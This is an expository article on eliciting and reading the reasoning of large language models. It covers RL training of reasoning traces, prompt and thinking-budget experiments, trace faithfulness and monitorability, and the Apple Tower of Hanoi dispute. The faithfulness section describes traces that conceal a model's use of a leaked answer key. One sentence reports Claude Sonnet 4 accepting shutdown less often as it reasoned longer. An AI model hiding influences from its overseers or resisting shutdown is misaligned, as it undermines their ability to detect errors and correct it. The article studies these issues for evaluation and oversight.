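# Eliciting and Reading the Reasoning of Large Language Models: Prompts, Scaffolds and the Faithfulness of Reasoning Traces

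## What reasoning models are and what an outside user can see of their reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. The full text of those steps is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, made the design well known, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek now work this way. Most people outside these companies use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send a request to the provider's servers and get text back. These users cannot see the numbers inside the model, and often they cannot read the trace.

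Anyone who tests or relies on a model under these conditions faces two questions. How much of a test score comes from the prompt, settings and surrounding software rather than the model? Does the reasoning a provider shows reflect the computation behind the answer well enough to reveal mistakes or misconduct?

### Why written steps add computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each a large set of calculations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Each run is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers however hard the next token is to predict.

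A model that answers directly has very few forward passes in which to compute the answer. If it writes its working first, each token it writes becomes input to later passes, which can then build on earlier results. A model that writes T tokens of working can carry out a chain of dependent operations roughly T times as long as a single pass allows.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and continues until the remainder is zero.

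1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last divisor, 21, is the answer. This pair takes three divisions. The pair 987 and 610 is similar in size but takes fourteen. No fixed number of steps is enough for every pair.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use this kind of case to define reasoning as a search. It starts from a question x, computes a state s₁ = f₁(x) and then further states sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁), and halts at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the next step and the stopping point k depend on intermediate results. Drawing on proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal, they argue that a single forward pass cannot do this in general, because its depth does not grow with the size of the problem. Writing out steps gets around this limit, since in an idealised setting a transformer (the standard architecture of language models)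 that writes t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps.

These proofs concern problems that grow without bound. A large model may well compute or recall the divisor of two small numbers without written steps, and the proofs don't show whether a given model uses the extra computation that written steps allow. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these models work internally, reports that reasoning models make effective use of about as many layers as the base models they were trained from. This is some evidence that the gains come from the longer text rather than from deeper work on each token.

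### From prompts to training

In 2022 researchers found that they could prompt ordinary language models to write out their working. Wei and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt, while Kojima and colleagues added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both methods, which are forms of chain-of-thought prompting, raised scores on multi-step problems. Developers also trained models on worked solutions, many of them written by people. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes its model, DeepSeek argued that human solutions are hard to supply at scale and that a model trained to imitate them is unlikely to find better methods than the ones it was shown.

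DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, did without demonstrations. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and a program checked them, comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against test cases. An attempt earned reward for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. The training algorithm then scored each attempt against the others on the same question, with an advantage

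Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and it made attempts above the group's average more probable and those below it less so. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer over the same period without any reward for length. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, length and accuracy both jumped.

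A right answer in the right format received the same reward whatever the trace contained. Training therefore encouraged traces that helped the model reach the right answer, but did not encourage accurate or readable ones. R1-Zero's traces mixed English with Chinese and were hard to follow. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand examples in a conversational style, and also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

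Researchers dispute whether such training creates ability or only brings out what the base model already has. As Hu and colleagues recount, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and reasoning models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With enough attempts, the base models caught up. However, Liu and colleagues (2025) found solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model had not produced. Later experiments on synthetic tasks may reconcile the two results, because reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can do when earlier training has supplied the component skills. If Yue and colleagues are even partly right, testing the base model with a single attempt per problem would have missed much of what it could do.

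### What a user sets and what comes back

An API user writes the prompt and chooses which tools to offer, such as a code interpreter or web search. The user also sets a thinking budget, a limit or effort setting that controls how many tokens the model may use for its trace. The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and determines when to stop.

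Thinking budgets and effort settings control reasoning only loosely. Anthropic describes its effort setting as soft guidance and treats only the cap on total output as strict, while Google warns that its Gemini models may overshoot or undershoot a token budget. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, recent Claude models determine for each request whether to produce a trace. Effort labels can also overlap. In DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a request for "low" effort on V4 Pro ran at "high", with a change announced for early August 2026. A tester comparing "low" with "high" under that rule would have run the same setting twice.

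Several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have no setting that turns reasoning off. Outside researchers therefore cannot run the simplest control experiment, comparing the same model with and without its reasoning trace.

The user gets back an answer and a count of the tokens used, including those in the trace. The user may also receive the raw trace, a reasoning summary (a shorter text that one of the provider's models writes from the raw trace), or nothing readable. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a separate field, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return at most a summary from their hosted models. Users can see the raw traces of models they download, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle those of its gpt-oss models.

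### Two readings of a low score

Elicitation means choosing the prompt, settings, tools and software to try to get the best performance a model is capable of. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it can but the testers elicited it badly.

OpenAI tells developers that its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for reasoning, and that a request can reach its token limit before any visible answer appears. Sample code in the same guide sets a limit of 300 tokens and handles this case, but OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for first experiments. If a tester kept the 300-token limit, asked hard mathematics questions and marked blank replies as wrong, the score would reflect the limit rather than the model's mathematical ability.

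Faults in a scaffold are harder to notice. If a scaffold switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API runs that request without thinking and raises no error. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's API drops a model's earlier reasoning if the scaffold has edited the conversation before that reasoning, for instance by shortening an old tool result to save space. In either case, the tester sees weaker performance with no obvious cause.

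The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation. Testers can only put a lower bound on this gap, equal to the largest improvement they have found, because a prompt they haven't tried might raise the score further. So a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that the model has it.

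Nwadike and colleagues point out that when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, the model can score well by answering from memory, so a test meant to measure reasoning measures recall instead. The answer alone does not show whether the model reasoned or remembered, which is a large part of the case for reading the trace.

### Legible, valid, faithful, monitorable

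A trace can be good or bad in several respects, and researchers who report that a model's reasoning "holds up" may have tested only one of them.

A trace is legible if its reader can follow it. The three divisions above are legible. If they alternated between English and Chinese, in the style of R1-Zero, they would still be correct, but someone who reads only English could not follow them.

Nwadike and colleagues define a valid trace as one whose steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. Checking validity requires no knowledge of the model. For example, a calculator is enough to show that a trace containing the line 462 = 3 × 147 + 11 is invalid, even if the trace ends with the right answer.

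Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the factors and computation that produced the answer. The trace with the slip may be quite faithful. If the model continues correctly from the wrong remainder, 11, it gets a greatest common divisor of 1, and that wrong answer is good evidence that the model used the written steps to produce it.

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of the trace can predict or detect a given behaviour, so it has to be judged separately for each behaviour. Suppose a model uses an answer key that it should have ignored. If its trace includes the remark "the key gives 21, so the working should end there", a reader can detect this even if the rest of the trace is a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

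Now suppose that a tester has accidentally left the answer key in the prompt. The model writes out the three correct divisions and answers 21. The trace is legible and valid, but if the model took its answer from the key and the divisions played no part, the trace is unfaithful. A reader checking for use of the key would find no sign of it, because the trace is identical to that of a model that worked the problem out.

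To tell the two apart, someone has to change something and run the model again, for example by replacing the 21 in the key with 33. If the answer changes to 33, the key influences the model. No correct series of divisions gives 33 for 1071 and 462, so a model that follows the wrong key has to make a false step, contradict its own working or mention the key. The influence of a correct key is harder to detect because it doesn't have to leave any sign in the reasoning.

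The other way is to alter the trace. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing whether changing a step predictably changes the answer, as it should if the answer depends on that step. If the experimenter changes the 21 in the second division to 11, a model that relies on its working should end at 1. If it still answers 21, that line may never have mattered, or the model may have noticed the error and corrected it. The experimenter has to read the continuation to see which.

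Researchers also disagree about how much a faithful trace must mention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), cited by Nwadike and colleagues, argue that many tests require a trace to name every cue that influenced the answer, and so wrongly classify an incomplete trace as one that played no causal part. A model might take 21 from the key and then actually carry out the divisions as a check. A trace that shows only the divisions would omit something important but still be part of how the model reached its answer.

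### Kinds of study

The table lists the main designs. The first four need only scores, so anyone with API access and a budget can run them. The others need text to read, and two of them usually need more than a commercial API returns. Editing a trace or measuring a model's internal states generally requires a model that researchers can run themselves, and comparing summaries with raw traces requires both texts.

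| What researchers do | Question the result can answer |
|---|---|
| Vary the wording, the worked examples or the thinking budget | How far does the score depend on the way the tester asks? |
| Put the correct algorithm in the prompt | Does the model fail at planning (deciding which steps to take) or at execution (carrying them out without error)? |
| Split the task, take a vote over several attempts, or add tools | Does the model fail because small errors accumulate over many steps? |
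| Run one model in several scaffolds | How much of a benchmark score is due to the software around the model? |
| Plant a hint in the prompt | Does the trace mention a factor that changed the answer? |
| Edit the trace, or measure the model's internal states | Does the answer depend on the written steps? |
| Compare summaries with raw traces | What does a user miss who sees only the summary? |
| Hand traces to a human or automated monitor | Does reading them catch errors and misconduct? |

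## Tests of prompt wording, examples and thinking budgets

The simplest experiment on elicitation keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes one thing about the request: its wording, the worked examples in it, or the thinking budget. The tester can't credit the whole change in score to the new prompt, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random. The same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, even when the prompt stays the same.

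### How far a score moves by chance

GPQA Diamond, a common test of reasoning models, has 198 multiple-choice science questions. Imagine a model that always gets 134 of them right, always gets 16 wrong and has an even chance on the other 48. On average it gets 158 right, a score of 79.8%. The number of right answers varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(48 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5 questions.

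The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 4.9 questions or 2.5 percentage points. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore easily differ by 3 or 4 points, and one pair in twenty will differ by about 5 points or more. If two prompts are run once each, a 3-point lead is little evidence that one is better.

The average can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In this example, about 24 questions switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, and most of the switches cancel out. A new prompt could likewise have a real effect without changing the average, if it fixed 20 answers and broke 20 others.

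To find such effects, a tester has to ask every question many times under each prompt. With 25 runs per prompt, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages drops from 2.5 points to 0.5. But on a single question that the model has an even chance of answering correctly, the difference in success rate between two identical prompts still has a standard deviation of 14 points after 25 runs each. Anyone who searches 198 questions for large differences will find a few by luck.

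Repeated runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. If the 198 questions are treated as a sample of all science questions of that kind, a single run has a standard error of √(0.798 × 0.202 / 198) ≈ 2.9 points, and 25 runs only reduce it to about 2.3. More runs can show whether a prompt matters on this test, but finding out whether it matters on others requires more questions.

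### Step-by-step instructions

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested wording directly on eight reasoning models of 2025, using questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer. Another cast the model as an expert LSAT instructor and told it to identify the premises, rule out each wrong choice with explicit reasons and confirm its selection. The last demanded a single letter and nothing else. Ku used 77 questions from a test newer than any of the models' training data, and 1,037 older ones. Some of the scores, in per cent:

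| Model | Questions | Minimal prompt | Expert, step by step | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,037 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,037 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,037 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 1,037 | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 77 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 70.1 |

The last model is a small one that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces. On the 77 questions, the letter-only prompt seemed to raise its score by 17 points. The differences between its three scores were statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the effect disappeared on the 1,037 questions.

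On the larger set, none of the eight models showed a significant overall difference between prompts. The test may have been too small to detect one, so Ku also checked whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points. They did in every comparison for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none for the two small models.

A model that scores 98% has almost no room to improve, so for the leading models this is mostly evidence that the prompts did no harm. The small models had plenty of room to improve but didn't, though the test could have missed an effect of a few points. The expert prompt also changed the persona and the instructions at the same time. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025), a review for life scientists, lists two studies in which an expert persona alone made no clear difference, one of them over 2,410 questions.

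The letter-only result makes sense because a reasoning model still produces its trace before it gives the letter. The same prompt would stop an ordinary language model from writing any working.

Ku's other experiments show that many individual answers can change while average accuracy barely does. When Ku shuffled the answer choices, the accuracy of the 7B model distilled from R1 went from 56.7% to 57.5%, but the model got 150 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 158 right that it had previously got wrong. Most of these changes are probably due to chance, since in a separate experiment with five samples per question, the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35.3% of questions. GPT-5 did so on 92.8%. Ku concludes that the leading models' errors are deterministic, but this is too strong for GPT-5, because its first sample missed about 28 of the 1,037 questions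 and a majority vote over the five samples corrected 18 of them.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compared direct and step-by-step prompts for 95 models on clinical text, and 82 scored lower with the step-by-step prompt. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 44.2 to 42.1, a drop larger than the reported error margins, and three smaller models from the R1 family lost a point or less. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, fell further, from 43.8 to 40.5.

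Romanov and Niederer reproduce figures from 2022 in which adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. *Effectiveness of Zero-shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts* (2025) added it to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that scores generally fell for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which is a reasoning model. In English, GPT-4o-mini did not improve in any subject. The two tests used different kinds of questions as well as different models. Much of MMLU tests recall, which leaves less to work out, and newer models often write out their working without being asked.

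The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reported that OpenAI has advised users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step", because the models already learned to do this in training. OpenAI's advice rests on how the models were trained, not on a measured comparison. Ku's results suggest that such instructions usually don't help, and the clinical results suggest that they sometimes do slight harm. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips*, an older page, recommends starting with general instructions and adding step-by-step ones to fix problems, but it also gives no scores to support its advice.

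Nobody has shown that these results carry over to the reasoning models of 2026. Other features of a prompt can still greatly affect those models' performance. Romanov and Niederer asked ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 to identify protocols, with ten trials per condition. When the background material came before the task, Opus got none right, ChatGPT one and Gemini three. A request to reflect on the answer raised these scores to nine, three and ten. Ten trials are enough to show that Opus improved, but ChatGPT's change from one to three could easily be luck. A single task can't show how often prompt order matters this much.

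### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question, and zero-shot prompting leaves them out. In its list of R1's limitations, *DeepSeek-R1* warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends zero-shot prompts that describe the problem and specify the output format. DeepSeek says it observed this during its own evaluations but gives no figures with the claim.

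*Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning under altered everyday rules. A later version of R1 scored a perfect 1.00 without examples and between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the rules. Among non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 0.89 to 0.67 with examples under one set of rules, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed at 0.97 or above throughout. Examples therefore lowered R1's scores in this test, but not obviously because it is a reasoning model.

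*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), by contrast, found that five worked examples improved a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on all six sets of problems. The paper reports relative changes, so this model's largest gain, +333%, is a rise from about 10% to 43.3%. With a baseline that low, the examples may have partly fixed some other problem, such as answers in the wrong format or traces that ran into the token limit. Another model in the R1 series did worse with the examples on four of the six sets.

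The content of the examples probably matters. In an experiment from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 example students with their actual grades reduced every model's errors. The examples gave the models data on which facts predict grades, and the models used them by looking for similar students. A worked solution to a mathematics problem gives a reasoning model much less new information.

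Results from September 2026 also vary with the task. Across the models that *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested, examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on sorting news texts but only 3.4 on legal texts, and Llama 3.3 70B got worse on both. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini-3.8-Flash, to name the item two steps to the right in a graph after seeing 0, 2, 8 or 32 examples. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 examples. The experimenters turned reasoning off, or set it to "low" for Gemini, and capped replies at 16 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that examples help a current model when it can't write out its reasoning, but not how they affect it when it can.

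Providers disagree about whether to include examples in prompts. OpenAI's guide for reasoning models, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says that these models often don't need examples and that users should try without them first. OpenAI also recommends trying zero-shot before few-shot on a general help page that doesn't single out reasoning models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, says that a few well-crafted examples "improve accuracy and consistency". Neither company presents test results alongside this advice. The published experiments support neither position as a general rule, so a tester who wants a model's best score has to test prompts with and without examples.

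### Longer and shorter thinking

More thinking can greatly improve accuracy on tasks that need many small steps. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, which answered 80.3% correctly with reasoning off and 99.3% with high reasoning. Two Claude models scored 100% in both settings, so the other four averaged 70.5% with reasoning off and 99.0% with high reasoning. Each model answered each item 100 times per setting, which makes the figures very precise for the items used, but there were only five items.

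*Post-Reasoning* (2026), drawing on the OptimalThinkingBench benchmark, lists algorithms, graph problems, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games among the tasks that generally benefit from extra reasoning. Extra reasoning helps little on simple factual questions and can even hurt performance. Ku's law test fits this pattern. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 scored 3.9 points lower on the logical reasoning questions but only 0.2 points lower on reading comprehension. GPT-5 scored 3.4 points lower overall. It answered 38 questions correctly only with thinking on, and 3 only with thinking off.

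A token limit that is too tight also lowers scores, but does so by leaving some replies without a readable answer. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a run of GPQA Diamond on twelve models with a cap of 2,048 tokens per reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 out of 198, or 41%, but 103 of its replies contained no readable answer, and it got 86% of the rest right. The experimenters raised the cap to 8,192 tokens and asked the failed questions again, after which 13 replies were still unusable.

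Once the budget is adequate, extra tokens bring less. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, ran three small open models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with budgets from 0 to 24,000 tokens. When a trace ended too early, their software inserted the word "Wait" so that the model continued. They took this method, budget forcing, from *s1* (2025), which reports that the methods it tested eventually stop improving or run into other limits. Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

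| Thinking budget (tokens) | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3% |
| 2,000 | 46.7% |
| 6,000 | 63.3% |
| 10,000 | 53.3% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% |
| 24,000 | 66.7% |

The rise from 23% is far too large to be chance, but the changes from 6,000 tokens onwards could be, because one problem is worth 3.3 points and a score near 70% has a standard error of about 8 points. The same caution applies to the claim in the paper's title. Iacobacci and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 80.0% when it used 24,000 tokens on three separate attempts and then condensed them into one answer, compared with 66.7% for a single long trace, a difference of four problems. The R1-distilled model scored 40.0% with both methods.

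Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema and colleagues designed tasks to elicit this effect. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In the probability version, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. In its traces, it kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was stable on the probability version and improved with more reasoning on the code version.

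In the grade-prediction task without examples, several models also got worse with more thinking. Hours of study have a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, the highest of any fact in the prompt. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but are weak predictors of grades.

These experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways, which do not provide equally strong evidence. In the "controlled" version, the experimenters changed the length of the traces by setting the budget. In the "natural" version, they drew five responses to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. DeepSeek-R1's most striking decline, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, appears only in the natural version, where the causation could run the other way, because a response may grow longer as the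 model tries to correct a mistake. The decline on logic puzzles was also clearer and more consistent in the natural version. But for Claude Opus 4 on the fruit questions, the decline appears in the controlled version as well, which is much stronger evidence that length itself caused it.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length. Their tasks show that longer thinking can reduce accuracy, but weren't designed to measure how often it does. Longer reasoning also changed how models answered questions about being switched off. The share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. A safety test that uses a single thinking budget could miss either change.

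### Answers with the trace suppressed

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, removed the reasoning trace from the output of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model normally writes its reasoning between two markers. They filled that space in advance with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its solution. This method requires control over the start of the model's output, which they did not have for closed models.

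On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, the model did about as well this way as with full thinking, and used less than a third of the tokens. On mathematics and coding problems it fell behind when it had one attempt, and caught up as the number of attempts grew. Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n recorded attempts at a problem are right, then

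pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A high pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise the right attempt, for example by running a proof checker. A user who needs one answer and can't check it gets no benefit.

In the paper's best-known comparison, which used equal token limits, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it at 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another American mathematics competition. The software ended the trace at the limit and forced an immediate answer, so the 28.9% largely reflects unfinished reasoning. With around 3,500 tokens, full thinking was ahead again on single attempts. These results are useful for deciding how to save tokens, but they don't show that the trace is useless. *AdaptThink* (2025), which emptied the reasoning section, found that thinking helped notably only on challenging problems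 and that skipping it could be better on simple ones.

Suppressing the trace also does not suppress the reasoning. The model that Ma and colleagues tested still wrote out a solution step by step in its answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models told to skip thinking began to reason anyway, sometimes without any marker. *The Metanym Game* found that models without a separate reasoning channel wrote derivations before their answers, and that the length of these derivations varied widely between providers. The same problem may affect Ku's comparison. The thinking-on scores come from the minimal prompt, which left models free to explain themselves in the answer. If the thinking-off runs used that prompt too, GPT-5's 3.4-point loss may understate how much it depends on written steps. Measuring that dependence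 requires restricting the answer as well as the trace, as the graph experiment did with its 16-token cap.

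## Experiments that give the model the algorithm

Experimenters can put a correct algorithm in the prompt to test whether a model fails a long puzzle because it lacks a plan or because it makes mistakes carrying one out. A higher score suggests that the model lacked a plan. An unchanged score suggests that it made mistakes in execution, provided that it used the algorithm and the algorithm left it nothing to plan.

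The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that reasoning models stop solving simple puzzles once the puzzles reach a certain size, and that giving the models the algorithm does not help. Critics responded within days, and the Apple team later revised the paper and replied to them.

### Apple's puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first moves the other N − 1 disks to the middle peg. The largest disk then goes to the third peg, and the N − 1 disks follow it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves,

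M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The same recipe works at every size, so a bigger puzzle takes longer but doesn't require a new idea.

The number of moves grows more slowly in the other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

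Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they could control the difficulty, and because models may have seen the usual mathematics tests in training. A simulator checked each answer by replaying its moves. Any illegal move made the answer wrong, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, o3-mini at two effort settings, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

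On the smallest puzzles the models without thinking did about as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead at medium sizes. At larger sizes both kinds fell to zero or close to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, and the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and practically none at nine. (Exactly 25 attempts can't produce 18.2%, so the number of attempts they scored evidently varied.)

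The traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter once accuracy was close to collapse, even though the models were mostly far from their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

For the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues then included pseudocode for a solution in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since finding a solution should take much more computation than following one, and they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as discovering them.

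### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Lawsen says Claude Opus largely wrote, argues that the failures come from the design of the experiment. One objection is that the longer solutions don't fit within the 64,000-token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000. The prompt also asked for complete lists of moves in the trace, so a model that wrote its list once there and once in the answer would already run out of space at 12 disks. Lawsen also cites outputs in which a model stopped and explained that it was avoiding a very long answer.

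In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and recorded where each solution first went wrong. With eight disks, the first error came at about move 40 of 255 (elsewhere in the paper they say 50), although the complete list would take only about 2,600 tokens. In the corrected version of his comment, Lawsen accepts that most models collapse well before the token limit, and suggests that they misjudge how much room they have and stop early. That can't be the whole explanation, because stopping early would leave a list unfinished but without errors, and the simulator found wrong moves. But Shojaee and colleagues did not report how many failures were wrong moves and how many were unfinished lists. They also discarded replies that did not follow the requested format, without saying whether an unfinished list counted as one.

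Lawsen was clearly right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study marked models as failing at those sizes. The revision drops them. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. That result still supports their claim that the models fail at River Crossing, though the results for six or more pairs were never evidence for it.

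Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials and gives no exact score. A bigger problem is that programs for these puzzles are standard and were probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues note in reply to critics who wanted the models to have tools. A model that reproduces such a program has the plan in some form, but it has not shown that it can carry out 255 moves, let alone 32,767.

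Another objection is that a long answer gives the software many chances to pick a wrong token by chance. To test this, the Apple team ran R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable token. R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there is only one eight-disk starting position and a model at temperature zero gives almost the same answer every time, so repeated runs amount to about one attempt at each size. Temperature zero also doesn't correct errors in the probabilities themselves. If the model gives a wrong move the highest probability, it will always make that move.

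### A re-test with shorter requests

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks, asked for only the next few moves, and repeated this from the position it reached, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks.

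They ran each size only ten times. Even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, but a model held back only by the length of its answer should have done much better than that. The shorter requests also added a difficulty, because a solver who sees only a position in the middle of the puzzle has to work out where it belongs in the recursion, while one who starts from the beginning can follow the recursion from there. And since one bad reply spoils the solution, a small chance of error on each request can still add up.

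In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. They began to fail at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, but went back and forth between positions without reaching the goal. This looks like a failure to keep track of the plan. Slips in execution are an unlikely cause, because they should eventually produce an illegal move.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing only on solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 moves, but the puzzle is very easy, although they present it as highly complex. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is across. No actor ever leaves their agent, so the rule never matters. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with few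 valid solutions.

On the 100-pair puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets through 197 moves nine times out of ten, so it must get about 99.95% of individual moves right. It can therefore produce a list nearly as long as the eight-disk solution when each move is simple enough, and length alone does not explain why it fails at the Tower of Hanoi.

### How much planning the algorithm saved

The test with a supplied algorithm reveals little if the model already knows the algorithm, a weakness that the dispute over length tends to obscure. The Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and in one trace that Shojaee and colleagues print, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recites the standard recursive method without having seen it in the prompt. Supplying the algorithm to a model that can already produce it should make no difference, whether the model's failures come from execution or from something else.

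The Apple team answered this objection with the Checker Jumping test. That puzzle is less familiar, so an algorithm should help a model that lacks a plan, but it didn't. However, the pseudocode they supplied is a blind search rather than a recipe for the solution. It tries every legal move in order and backs up whenever it gets stuck. With two checkers on each side, a model that followed it literally would make six moves into dead ends before it found the eight-move solution, and larger boards have more dead ends. Carrying out this search takes longer and is harder than solving the puzzle with a good plan. The prompt also made using the algorithm optional.

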